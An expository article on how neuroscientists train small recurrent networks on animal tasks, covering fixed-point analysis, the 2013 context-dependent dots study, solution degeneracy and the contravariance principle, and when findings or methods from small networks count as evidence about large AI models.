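# Recurrent networks trained on neuroscience tasks as evidence about what AI systems represent

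## How neuroscientists use recurrent networks trained on tasks

Recurrent neural networks are artificial networks that update an internal state step by step. Neuroscientists train small ones on the tasks they give to monkeys and rats, then compare the activity inside the networks with recordings from the animals' brains. Using this work to support claims about what large AI models have learned requires inferring that findings from small networks also hold in large models, and that methods that work on small networks also give correct results on large ones.

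Neuroscientists use recurrent networks trained on tasks largely because brains are hard to observe. *How to optimize neuroscience data utilization and experiment design* (Tuckute, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) reports that current techniques can measure hundreds or even thousands of neurons at once in an awake animal. But a macaque's brain has billions, and the connections among the recorded neurons are mostly unknown. In a simulated network, a researcher can read every unit and connection, replay a trial exactly, and change one number to see what happens.

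Models built by hand offer the same access, but their designers put a known mechanism into them. Sussillo and Barak (2012) pointed out in *Opening the Black Box* that training specifies the function a network should perform but not how the network performs it. Researchers have to work out the mechanism afterwards, and it may be one that nobody had proposed.

### The update rule and its training

A recurrent network follows the rule h_t = F(h_(t-1), x_t). Here x_t is the input at time step t, and h_t is the hidden state, the list of unit activities that the network carries from one step to the next. In the simplest version F is a weighted sum passed through a squashing function:

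h_t = tanh(W h_(t-1) + U x_t + b)

The matrix W holds the connections among the units, U holds the connections from the inputs, and b is a list of constants. The output is a linear readout, y_t = V h_t + c, so each output is a weighted sum of the unit activities plus a constant. F stays the same at every step, so any information the network carries forward about earlier inputs has to be in the hidden state.

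These networks are tiny by the standards of current AI. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used networks with 64, 128 or 256 units. Some followed the simple rule above, and others had gates, extra components that control how much of the old state carries over at each update.

Training starts from random weights. The researcher runs the network on a batch of trials and computes an error, such as the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. An algorithm called backpropagation through time works from the last time step back to the first to compute how the error would change with each weight. Gradient descent then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated this 20,000 times with batches of 64 trials.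 Their training minimized only the task error and a penalty on large weights.

Nobody fits the network to brain recordings in this procedure, which makes any resemblance between network and brain interesting. However, the network's learning process is a poor model of an animal's. According to *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics*, the usual algorithms are not biological and need a constant supervisory signal, whereas an animal in most experiments gets only an occasional, delayed reward. Comparing a trained network with a trained animal therefore reveals little about how either learned.

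### Fixed points and the 3-bit memory task

Reading a trained network's weights one by one explains very little about how it works. Sussillo and Barak proposed treating the network as a dynamical system and looking first for its fixed points. In a dynamical system, the current state and input determine the next state. A fixed point is a hidden state p that the update rule F leaves unchanged under constant input x, so p = F(p, x). States that change very slowly can serve the same purpose, and researchers often count them as fixed points too.

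Near a fixed point a complicated network behaves almost like a simple linear one:

h_t ≈ p + J (h_(t-1) − p)

The Jacobian, J, is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives the change in unit i's next value per small change in unit j's present value. Replacing F by this approximation is called linearisation. It is useful because the motion then splits into separate directions, the eigenvectors of J, each with its own multiplier, the eigenvalue. A small displacement along a direction shrinks if the eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, grows if it is larger, and persists if the eigenvalue is 1. (Sussillo and Barak wrote their networks in continuous time, where the threshold is an eigenvalue with real part zero.) A fixed point is stable if displacements shrink in every direction, and is a saddle point if they shrink in some directions and grow in others.

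Their clearest demonstration used a memory task. The network has three inputs and three outputs. Each input occasionally delivers a brief pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output must hold the sign of that input's most recent pulse while ignoring the other two inputs. Each output can hold either sign independently, so the network must be able to store any of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units on this task, using a method called FORCE instead of ordinary gradient descent. They then took 600 states that the network passed through during the task and searched numerically from each one for nearby fixed points, where the state would stop changing. They found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of remembered bits. When no pulse arrives, the state stays at one of these eight, so the memory lasts. Of the other 18, two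 had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The remaining 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, lying between the stable points.

To test whether the network used the saddles, the two researchers varied the size of one input pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the path of the network's state passed closer to a saddle, until it ended in the neighbouring memory instead. The saddle marks the boundary between keeping an old bit and storing a new one. Nobody had designed the saddles into the network. Some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them, a redundancy absent from classic hand-designed memory networks.

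Maheswaranathan and colleagues later used gradient descent to train networks on the same task. These networks also stored the eight memories as eight stable fixed points, although the geometry of their activity differed between network types.

### Motion, colour and a cue

*Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) is the standard example of this approach. The researchers trained two macaques to watch a patch of moving coloured dots for 750 milliseconds. They rewarded the monkeys for an eye movement to the target that matched either the prevailing direction of the dots, left or right, or their prevailing colour, red or green. The shape and colour of the point on which the monkey fixed its gaze indicated whether direction or colour mattered on that trial. The strength of the motion and colour signals changed at random from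 trial to trial, so the same dots could require opposite answers under different cues. Both animals learned to follow the relevant signal and largely ignore the other.

The researchers recorded in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in choosing and making eye movements. They collected 388 responses from single neurons and 1,014 from small clusters whose signals they did not separate. Most of these came from different sessions, so the team built a composite "population response" by averaging the activity of each neuron or cluster for each kind of trial, then combining the averages as if everything had been recorded at the same time.

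Individual neurons were hard to interpret because many responded to a mixture of motion, colour, context and the upcoming choice. The team therefore treated the activity of the whole population at one moment as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. They kept the 12 directions in which activity varied most and used linear regression to find four axes within them, one each for choice, motion, colour and context. Each trial was then a path through this space.

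At the time, a common explanation of such flexibility was early selection, in which the brain filters out the irrelevant signal before it reaches the circuit that decides. The recordings from monkey A did not fit this explanation, because motion pushed the population along the motion axis by a similar amount whether or not it was relevant, and the same was true of colour. Strong irrelevant motion produced a larger deflection than relevant motion of medium strength, yet had almost no effect on the animal's choice. The axes hardly turned between contexts, which also seemed to rule out explanations in which the cue rotates the input or the choice signal. The motion result was the same in monkey F, but its colour signal overlapped heavily with its choice signal, so the researchers could neither accept nor reject early selection for colour in that animal.

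So the same input reached the same circuit in both contexts but affected the decision in only one. To find out how, the team trained a recurrent network on a version of the task. The network received a noisy motion signal, a noisy colour signal and two context inputs set to 0 or 1. At the end of the stimulus it had to output +1 or −1 according to the relevant evidence. The team started with random connections and trained them with backpropagation.

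The comparison with the brain consisted of drawing the same kind of paths for the network and looking at them. The network reproduced the main features of the recordings:

- evidence accumulated as gradual movement along the choice axis;
- motion and colour pushed the state off that axis in proportion to their strength;
- the axes and the size of the inputs barely changed with context;
- the two contexts occupied different regions of the space.

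The network's motion and colour signals lasted as long as the input did, whereas the monkeys' signals faded before the dots disappeared. The authors suggested that in the brain the sensory input weakens once the animal has reached a decision.

The team also used the network to check their regression method, because its weights gave the true input directions. Run on the network's simulated activity, the regression recovered the choice axis correctly. Its estimated input axes were close to the true inputs when a signal was irrelevant, but when the signal was relevant they pointed mostly along the direction of accumulation. The monkey data alone could not have shown this bias.

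### The mechanism inside the network

With the sensory inputs off, the network had many fixed points in each context, arranged roughly along a line. The state could drift freely between neighbouring points on the line, but a displacement in any other direction quickly died away. This arrangement is called a line attractor. It is useful for making decisions because the state's position along the line records the evidence so far and holds when no new evidence arrives. The line had a stable point at each end, one for each choice.

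Selecting the input required a second mechanism. A pulse of evidence pushes the state off the line, and the state then returns to the line, usually at a different point. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (Pagan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) derives the size of this shift. Near a fixed point, the displacement r follows dr/dt = M r. When r is written in the eigenvectors of M, every component decays exponentially except the one with eigenvalue zero, which stays constant. The lasting shift along the line is therefore that component of the initial push. If the push is the vector i, the component equals s · i, where s is the left eigenvector of M for eigenvalue zero. Mante and colleagues called s the selection vector.

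A made-up example in two dimensions shows what this does. The line attractor runs along the horizontal axis. A motion pulse pushes the state from the origin to (1, 1) and a colour pulse pushes it to (1, −1), so at first both move it one unit along the line. The state then relaxes back to the line at right angles to s. In the motion context, s = (1, 1). After a motion pulse the state moves from (1, 1) to (2, 0), which doubles the motion evidence. After a colour pulse it moves from (1, −1) to (0, 0), which erases the colour evidence. In the colour context, s = (1, −1), so the colour evidence is doubled and the motion evidence is erased.

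In each context, the trained network's selection vector lined up with the relevant input and lay at right angles to the irrelevant one. How far a pulse first moved the state along the line did not predict how far along it the state would end up. The connections were the same in both contexts, but the context input held the state in a different region in each, so the nonlinear units responded differently and the local matrix M changed.

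The 2013 study showed that this mechanism is sufficient for the task and compatible with most of the recordings, but not that the monkeys' brains use it. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, described the original match as only qualitative and fitted models directly to the same recordings. In one class of models, the cue changed only the recurrent dynamics, as in the trained network, while in the other it changed only the inputs. The two classes fitted about equally well. Both needed several input dimensions for motion and several for colour, whereas the trained network had one of each.

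Pagan and colleagues, among them Mante and Sussillo, came to a similar conclusion by another route. They found that the form of linearisation used in 2013 could not have detected a change in that network's effective inputs. When they used a form that could, networks trained by backpropagation still mostly relied on a changing selection vector. But the team also constructed networks that used other mechanisms, and these produced paths qualitatively like those of the animals, so average paths are not enough to identify the mechanism. Numerical similarity scores are not enough either. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) found that which trained networks come closest to the 2013 recordings depends on the score used.

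The network contributed a hypothesis detailed enough for later researchers to test against alternatives. Researchers still often train recurrent networks for this reason. For example, *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* (Kim, Chow and Averbeck, 2025) studied prefrontal activity alongside recurrent networks.

### What counts as a representation

Descriptions of such experiments easily slip into saying that a population "represents" motion or choice. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) notes that neuroscientists report high uncertainty about which findings count as evidence for a representation. A workable definition, which *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes as the pragmatic view of many researchers, is that activity represents information if the information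 can be reliably decoded from it and changing the activity changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. For instance, if a pattern stands for a stimulus, reactivating it without the stimulus should still produce the response to that stimulus.

Pohl and colleagues measure the first condition by what they call sensitivity, I(s; r) / H(s), which is the information that the activity r carries about a feature s, divided by the total uncertainty about s. It ranges from 0 to 1. In their example of how sensitivity can mislead, all the ripe apples in an experiment are red, so activity that tracks colour also appears to track ripeness. Only apples that are both ripe and green can distinguish the two. A decoder, such as a linear probe trained to read a variable from activity, can mislead in the same way.

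The dots task shows why the second condition matters. In the motion context, the colour of the dots can still be decoded from monkey A's prefrontal activity, yet it has little influence on what the animal does. Decoding alone would make colour seem about equally important in both contexts. The 2013 study did not alter the monkeys' prefrontal activity, so its brain data mainly address the first condition. In the network, the team did intervene. They placed the state at a fixed point, delivered a one-millisecond pulse of motion or colour, and tracked the effect on the accumulated evidence. Pagan and colleagues used light to silence a comparable frontal region in three rats, and performance suffered. This shows that the region is necessary for the task, but it would take a much finer intervention to show that a particular pattern of activity within it carries the evidence.

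### Transformers

Neuroscientists also compare brains with models that have a very different design. Tuckute and colleagues report that language models that predict the next word better also tend to predict human brain activity during language processing better, though the finding is contested.

Most current language models, including the most capable ones, called frontier models, are built mainly on the transformer architecture. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each token's position, every layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to that vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. Part of the update comes from attention, which compares the current token's vector with itself and with those of all earlier tokens, converts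 the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, and uses them to mix in information from those positions. The rest comes from a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, a linear readout gives every possible next token a score, which the model converts into a probability. The basic training again uses gradient descent, here to reduce the error in predicting the next token. A recurrent network has to fit everything it keeps from the past into one hidden state of fixed size, whereas a transformer can use stored information from each earlier token in its context whenever it computes a new one.

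## How a small network could count as evidence about a large one

Neuroscientists use trained networks to generate hypotheses about mechanism and to test methods of data analysis, as *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2019) describes. Mante and colleagues used their network for the dots task in both ways. Each use has a counterpart in the study of large AI models. In a transfer of findings, a researcher concludes that a representation or mechanism found in a small network is also present in the large model. In a transfer of methods, a researcher concludes that an analysis that works on small networks also gives true answers on the large model. These inferences rest on different premises, and one can be correct when the other is not.

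### Transferring a finding

Call the task T and the mechanism M. A transfer of findings has four premises:

1. Networks trained on T learn M.
2. They learn M because T requires it, and not because of the modeller's choices, such as the type of unit, the training algorithm or the penalty on large weights.
3. The large model performs T.
4. The large model's architecture, scale and training give it no other way to perform T.

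Experiments on small networks can at best show that small networks need M, so the argument needs the fourth premise to cover the large model. That premise would be redundant if T required every possible system to have M.

Suppose someone argued from the 2013 network that a language model relies on a changing selection vector when a user asks it to judge a review's tone and ignore its length. The first premise mostly holds for the dots task, but the second fails because Pagan and colleagues built networks that perform the task by other mechanisms. The language model's task is also only loosely similar, since the model receives an instruction and a text instead of two noisy signals. The model could also use attention to give little weight to the irrelevant material when mixing in information from earlier tokens, which would be a form of early selection.

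Recurrent networks trained on the same task can solve it in different ways. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) trained networks on three tasks that involve timing or comparing stimuli, and found qualitatively different solutions even among networks with identical hyperparameters (the settings a researcher fixes before training).

Agreement among networks does not establish the second premise either. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a bias in training towards simple solutions, sometimes so strong that networks trained on the same task all end up with effectively the same minimal one. It cites a large population of networks, trained on a context-dependent decision task, that occupied only one corner of the range of solutions compatible with neural data. A researcher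 who saw only those networks could easily have mistaken an effect of the training procedure for a requirement of the task. The contravariance principle, that harder tasks have fewer solutions, would make the second premise more plausible for hard tasks.

### Transferring a method

A transfer of methods has two premises:

- (a) The method gives the known answer on small networks.
- (b) The conditions that made it succeed there also hold in the large model.

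Neither premise mentions M or T. A method for finding line attractors could transfer to the large model and correctly detect none there.

The 2013 regression check shows that a researcher has to state premise (a) narrowly, because a method can work for one quantity and fail for another in the same network. Mante and colleagues could compare the regression's answers with the true input directions, which they knew from the network's weights. The regression recovered the choice axis but misplaced the input axes whenever a signal was relevant.

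Premise (b) requires knowing why the method worked. Regression of this kind works well when the experimenter already knows which variables matter, can vary them independently, and can find each one along roughly a single direction in the activity. An experimenter can arrange the first two conditions for a network with two sensory inputs and a context cue, but can't assume they hold for a language model reading ordinary text. Failures usually carry over more easily than successes, because if a method gets a simple, fully known network wrong, there is little reason to trust it on a harder one.

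### How much a finding is worth

Researchers will rarely know that all the premises of a transfer are true, so they need to measure how much a finding should change their minds. One common measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. According to the law of likelihood, proposed by the philosopher Ian Hacking and restated in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022), data support one hypothesis over another whenever this ratio exceeds 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes the ratio as an objective measure of support when its probabilities are objective. For neural networks, these probabilities are mostly judgements, and the numbers below are only illustrative.

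Let H be the hypothesis that the large model uses M, and let E be the finding that a small network trained on T uses M. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose a researcher starts with a probability of 0.2 that the large model uses M, which is odds of 0.25, and thinks the small network would use M with probability 0.9 if the large model does and 0.6 if it does not. Finding M in the small network then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The odds rise to 0.375, and the probability rises only to about 0.27. If the 0.6 were 0.1 instead, the odds would be multiplied by 9 and rise to 2.25, and the probability would rise to about 0.69.

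Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 1,000 cases like this one, the large model uses M in 200, and the small network also uses it in 180 of those. Of the other 800 cases, the small network uses M in either 480 or 80. A researcher who finds M in the small network and expects it in the large one will therefore be right in 180 of 660 cases if that count is 480, or in 180 of 260 if it is 80.

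The experiment on the small network is identical in both versions. The difference lies in how often the small network would use M when the large model does not, and this can happen in two ways. The modeller's choices may have produced M without any help from the task, or the task may force M on small networks while the large model has another way to perform it. Let a be the probability that the small network uses M when the task does not force it to. Let n be the probability, given that the large model does not use M, that the task nevertheless forces M on small networks. Then:

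P(E | not H) = n + (1 − n) a

If the large model performs T and has no other way to do so, n is zero and the denominator is just a. The ratio is then 9 if a is 0.1 and 1.5 if a is 0.6. But the ratio also falls to 1.5 if a stays at 0.1 and n is about 0.56. The denominator therefore depends on the second and fourth premises, about what the task requires and what alternatives the large model has. Because the numerator cannot exceed 1, the evidence can be strong only if the denominator is small. If the large model does not perform T at all, the requirements of T have no bearing on it, and the ratio is close to 1.

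The formula also implies a limit on what more experiments on small networks can achieve. If a researcher trains networks with different units, algorithms and penalties, and M appears in all of them, the modeller's choices become an unlikely explanation and their contribution to the denominator shrinks towards zero. Because the other contribution, n, stays at 0.56, the ratio can never exceed about 1.8, and the researcher's probability can never rise above about 0.31, however many small networks show M. Raising that probability further requires evidence about the large model or its architecture.

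### The same argument about black holes

Physicists and philosophers have debated a similar inference. Theory predicts that black holes emit thermal radiation, called Hawking radiation, that is far too weak for astronomers to detect. Experimenters have therefore looked for its counterpart in fluids that flow too fast for sound waves to escape. In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) proved that such an experiment can raise the probability that real black holes emit the radiation, provided that the models of both systems share a background assumption that the experiment supports. They also found that the gains in probability level off as experimenters add new kinds of fluid, so even a very wide range of experiments would not settle whether black holes emit it. For neural networks, the shared assumption would be that T forces M on both small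 and large networks.

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that this begs the question. The fluid experiment bears on black holes only if the physics used to describe black holes is adequate, and that is part of what the experiment was supposed to confirm. *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2019) concedes that the inference involves a form of circularity, but points out that the critics accept other inductive inferences, which makes it possible to reduce their doubts.

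The objection has less force for AI. Crowther and colleagues direct it only at targets that nobody can examine, whereas a researcher with access to a large model's weights and activity can look for M there directly. A researcher who merely assumes that the small network and the large model share a constraint begs the question, but can check whether they do.

### Existence proofs

The weakest use of a small network is to show that a network can perform T by means of M, and a single network that does so is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) lists such proofs of principle among the functions of exploratory models, which scientists use more to open up lines of inquiry than to represent a target faithfully. For example, the 2013 network showed that a recurrent circuit can disregard an irrelevant signal without filtering it out beforehand, whether or not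 the monkeys' brains do the same.

An existence proof makes M a hypothesis worth testing on the large model. In the numerical example, it might help justify starting at 0.2 instead of almost zero. It does not show how common M is among networks that perform T, and it applies to another architecture only if that architecture can carry out the same steps.

Existence proofs are much stronger when they count against a claim of necessity. A single network that performs a task without a given mechanism is enough to refute the claim that the task requires that mechanism. Pagan and colleagues refuted the claim that a changing selection vector is necessary by constructing networks that perform the task without one.

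### From brains to AI models

In the original use, neuroscientists eventually use brain data to judge whether the network was a good guide. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, treat recurrent networks as testbeds for generating and evaluating hypotheses about mechanism. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* describes a research programme in which networks have a central role of supplying several competing hypotheses, which researchers then compare with experimental data on an equal footing. A wrong hypothesis does little harm when it will be tested this way. But an argument that goes straight from a small network to a conclusion about an AI model omits the comparison, so the conclusion depends entirely on the argument's premises.

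Using a small recurrent network as evidence about a transformer has one advantage over using it as evidence about a brain, which is that both networks are trained by gradient descent and, as far as anyone knows, brains are not. But neuroscientists train the network and the animal on versions of the same task, whereas developers train a language model mainly to predict text, so a researcher has to establish separately that the model performs the task. There is also less reason to use a stand-in for an AI model, because researchers can inspect the model directly.

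### Hypotheses or organisms

Researchers disagree about what kind of thing a trained network is, which affects what a finding in one can support. Many treat a network as a hypothesis, a proposed mechanism stated precisely enough to be shown wrong. Tuckute and colleagues focus on models that can process arbitrary stimuli, perform the behaviour of interest well and make explicit, testable predictions. *Setting up for failure* (2025) argues that hypotheses about the neural mechanisms of cognition should take the form of recurrent networks, and that an automated procedure should fit them to behaviour in detail. Its networks are trained to reproduce the errors seen in experiments, on the grounds that some mechanisms can be detected only in patterns of variability, which are lost in averages.

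Others treat a network as an organism to experiment on. McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argued that networks can help scientists develop theories but are not themselves theories or simulations of theories. Musall, Urai and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing behavioral diversity to understand circuits for cognition*, called networks "artificial model organisms". Researchers know every connection in such a network and can train thousands of networks to study the range of solutions to one task.

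*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva's 2026 essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, extends this view to large pretrained models. In a traditional model, researchers specify the mechanism they think is important and test whether it explains the observations. A pretrained model, like a mouse or fruit fly, has mechanisms that no neuroscientist designed. Toneva concludes that researchers must first discover what the model computes, then perturb the parts they have identified and see what changes. A high score for predicting brain activity is not enough, since it can reflect a side effect such as word length. If a model resembles the brain too little to be useful, Toneva proposes training it further on brain recordings from people listening to audiobooks or watching films.

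This programme faces a difficulty that Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, described in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026): "You can't explain one black box with another black box." Small recurrent networks partly avoid this difficulty because researchers have worked out how some of them operate, down to individual fixed points. An argument from one of these networks to a large model therefore at least starts from something researchers understand.

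We can treat a small network as a hypothesis about a large model, which we then need to test on the large model, or as an organism, in which case we need a reason to generalise from one kind of organism to another. Biologists can often appeal to common descent. Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, objected to McCloskey's comparison with animal research, arguing that rats and humans share much of their physiology and evolutionary history, which justifies generalising between them, whereas networks and humans have no such connection. The features that two artificial networks do share, such as gradient descent and units that apply a nonlinear function to a weighted sum, give little reason to expect M in particular, because nearly all neural networks have them, including those that perform T without M.

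The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related problem. On one influential account, a model organism needs a scope, the range of systems to which its results extend, and a target, the phenomena it represents. It is unclear what either would be for a deep network. The entry cites a 2021 argument by the philosopher Hardalupas that deep networks are closer to "Krogh organisms", species that biologists choose because one feature is unusually easy to study. Physiologists chose the squid, for example, because its very large axon made electrical measurements easier. Results from such species do not usually generalise in the way that results from model organisms can. A small recurrent network is much like a Krogh organism, since a large part of its appeal is that it is easy to analyse.

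AI safety researchers use "model organism" more loosely, often for language models in which they have deliberately produced a bad behaviour to study it. The essay *On model organisms* compares these to mice bred to develop a disease, which may differ from the human disease of the same name. It proposes reserving the term for models trained the way AI companies really train them, and gives Google's Gemma models as the clearest case. That definition would allow a Gemma model to serve as a model organism for other language models, but would exclude a recurrent network trained on the dots task.

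## Whether a task determines what a network learns

To apply a finding about a mechanism in a small network to a large model, a researcher has to show that networks learn the mechanism because the task requires it. One test is to train many networks on the same task and compare what they learn. If the task determines the mechanism, they should all learn the same one. But networks that perform equally well often learn different mechanisms, which neuroscientists call solution degeneracy.

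How much variety researchers find among networks depends partly on what they compare. Two networks can differ in their weights, their geometry (how the activity patterns for different inputs lie relative to one another), or their dynamics (how the activity changes from one step to the next and where its fixed points are).

### The contravariance principle

Cao and Yamins argued in 2024 that harder tasks leave fewer solutions, an idea known as the contravariance principle. In *Contravariance Theory* (2026), Yamins and Nayebi state the principle for networks of a fixed size: as a task gets harder, its solutions become less spread out, and any two of them are more likely to be alike in important respects. The reasoning is that each extra demand rules out some networks. A network that can store three bits can also store two, because a user can ignore the third, but many that can store two cannot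 store three. The principle might explain why networks trained to recognise objects come to resemble visual areas of the brain without being fitted to brain recordings.

The principle offers less support to arguments from small recurrent networks. Frontier models perform much harder tasks than the ones neuroscientists give to small networks, so the principle implies that more solutions are open to the small networks. A small network may therefore learn a solution that the harder task rules out.

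The reasoning also has a gap, because ruling out solutions can increase the average difference between those that remain, even though it cannot increase the largest difference. For example, removing the three 5s from the numbers 1, 5, 5, 5 and 9 raises the average gap between pairs from 3.2 to 8. The principle also concerns every network that could perform the task, whereas researchers see only the ones that training produces. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* raises the further possibility that a complex task allows several algorithms where a simple task does not.

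Yamins and Nayebi prove versions of the principle for layered networks. Many of these use units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They measure difficulty as m, the smallest number of units whose nonlinearity a layer must use to keep the error below a given level. Suppose a linear map (plus a constant) converts the inputs of network A's units into those of network B's units, both at this layer and at the next. If A's layer has d units, at least a fraction m/d of them must each match a single unit in B, apart from a change of scale. For example, if d is 100 and m is 80, at least 80 of A's units have a counterpart in B. The proof relies on the kink in a ReLU's response at zero. A linear map cannot remove a kink, so if the kinks in the two networks did not line up, their activity would not be linearly related at the next layer.

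This guarantee is weak for networks with many more units than the task needs. If a layer had 1,000 units and the task needed 80, the theorem would guarantee a match for only 8 percent of the layer's units. It also assumes that the two networks are similar at both layers. Another of Yamins and Nayebi's theorems requires similarity only at the final layer and derives the match at earlier layers. However, it applies only to networks without redundant units, and it allows for rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether brains and trained networks have redundant units, and whether learning steers networks towards the exceptions. The theorems as stated also assume that each layer has its own weights, while a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step. The evidence for recurrent networks is mostly experimental.

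### A survey of thousands of networks

Maheswaranathan and colleagues carried out the first large survey of this kind. They combined four architectures (one simple and three gated) with two activation functions, three network sizes and four strengths of the penalty on large weights, which gave 96 configurations. The activation function, either tanh or ReLU, is the nonlinear function each unit applies to its summed input. The team trained each configuration from 30 random starting points, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

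One of the three tasks was the 3-bit memory task. In another, a constant input set the frequency of a sine wave that the network had to produce. In the third, which resembled the dots task, the network received two noisy signals and had to report the running total of the one a cue selected.

The researchers compared geometry using similarity scores that measure how well a linear transformation can align two networks' responses to the same inputs. In all three tasks, the networks clustered by architecture and by activation function. The scores were sometimes more sensitive to these choices than to whether the network had been trained. On the inputs of the running-total task, trained ReLU networks were on average more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks. A high score between a network and a brain could therefore reflect a modelling choice unrelated to the task.

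The fixed points varied much less. For the memory task, the team started each network 100 times from states close to each of its fixed points and recorded where it ended up. They graphed the results, with fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as links. The graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions. In the sine-wave task, networks of every type had one fixed point for each frequency, in the middle of a circular path, and the linearised dynamics around it oscillated at close to the required frequency. In the running-total task, every type formed an approximate line attractor.

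The networks still differed within this shared structure. The simple networks kept the running total in a single direction with an eigenvalue of 1, whereas the gated networks had many eigenvalues near 1 and spread the total over several directions. The arrangement of points along the line attractor also varied with the activation function. The graph comparison for the memory task somewhat overstates the agreement, because it required networks to have the same number of fixed points and the researchers discarded the fewer than 10 percent that did not have the usual number.

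The survey is good evidence that the architecture did not produce the fixed points in networks trained on these tasks. It cannot show that the tasks produced them, because the team trained every network by the same kind of gradient descent, which could also be the cause.

### What makes networks more alike

The contravariance principle predicts that networks should become more alike as their task gets harder. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this by training 3,400 networks on four tasks: storing several bits, producing sine waves, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, and working out a position from a record of direction and speed. For each condition, they trained 50 networks from different random weights and stopped training at a fixed error so that all the networks performed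 about equally well.

They measured variety at three levels:

- For dynamics, they fitted each network's activity with a linear rule that predicts the next step, and measured how far the rules differed between networks.
- For weights, they measured the distance between the networks' recurrent connections after matching up the units, whose order is arbitrary.
- For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials, or of the delay in the comparison task, and measured how much the networks' errors varied.

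They made the tasks harder mainly by adding channels, for example by asking for more bits. In the comparison task they also tried a longer delay and an extra output for the size of the difference. All these changes made the dynamics more alike and the weights less alike.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
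| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring simpler connections | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning, in the second row, may explain the opposite effects on dynamics and weights. A network can sometimes solve an easy task by slightly adjusting its random starting weights and using the features they already provide. A harder task forces it to build new features, which changes the weights more. Networks with different starting weights can then end up further apart, even if they build similar features. Huang and colleagues found that weights did change more on harder tasks. When they strengthened feature learning directly through a training setting, the dynamics again became more alike and the weights less alike.

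These results support the principle for dynamics and contradict it for weights. They also don't show that hard tasks leave only one solution. The researchers estimated the noise in their measure by comparing two halves of a single network's activity. The differences between separate networks were about ten times larger on average, so the networks' dynamics remained distinguishable. When the researchers compared the geometry of the activity instead, they found no consistent trend as tasks became harder. Adding channels makes a task harder mostly by repeating it, which is a much smaller change than going from a memory task to writing a computer program.

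Networks became more alike as Huang and colleagues widened them from 64 to 256 units, and a finer sweep from 32 to 512 units on the 3-bit task gave the same result. This seems encouraging for inferences about large models, but the strength of feature learning was held constant in the main comparison. Under standard training, wider networks often learn fewer new features, which can make their dynamics less alike. Large networks could also closely resemble one another while differing from every small network.

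Huang and colleagues found that stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike on the trials they had trained on, but in most of the tasks their errors on longer trials became larger and more varied. They suggest that the networks had overfitted, learning the training trials too closely to cope with new ones.

### Tasks with several solutions

The networks in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* differed qualitatively. The simplest had two neurons and four weights, and were trained to start at state (1, 0) and be at (0, 1) ten time units later. Of 10,000 trained networks, some settled at a fixed point near the target, some kept circling past it, and some passed through it once and then decayed to zero. The training error depended only on the state at time ten, so what a network did afterward did not affect it.

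Networks trained on the same neuroscience task also learned different solutions. In one task, a network receives a "Ready" pulse and later a "Set" pulse, and must produce a "Go" pulse after an equal interval. In some networks, the state followed the same path towards the Go output during both intervals, and the Set pulse sent the state back to an earlier point on that path. Other networks used separate regions of the state space for the two intervals.

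All the networks did well on the intervals they had trained on, which were 20 to 50 steps long. On longer intervals, a network that reused the same path could produce its Go pulse before Set arrived, because its state had already reached the end of the path. A network that used separate regions went into a repeating cycle while it waited, and could respond again to a second Set pulse. Of 400 simple networks, 93 percent fell into just four types.

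Architecture affected which types appeared. One type that never occurred among the 400 simple networks was the most common among networks with a particular kind of gate. A researcher who studied only simple networks would have missed it. Activity on ordinary trials did not always reveal a network's type either. A classifier trained on features of that activity did better than chance but confused two types that differed only in what happened after the Go pulse.

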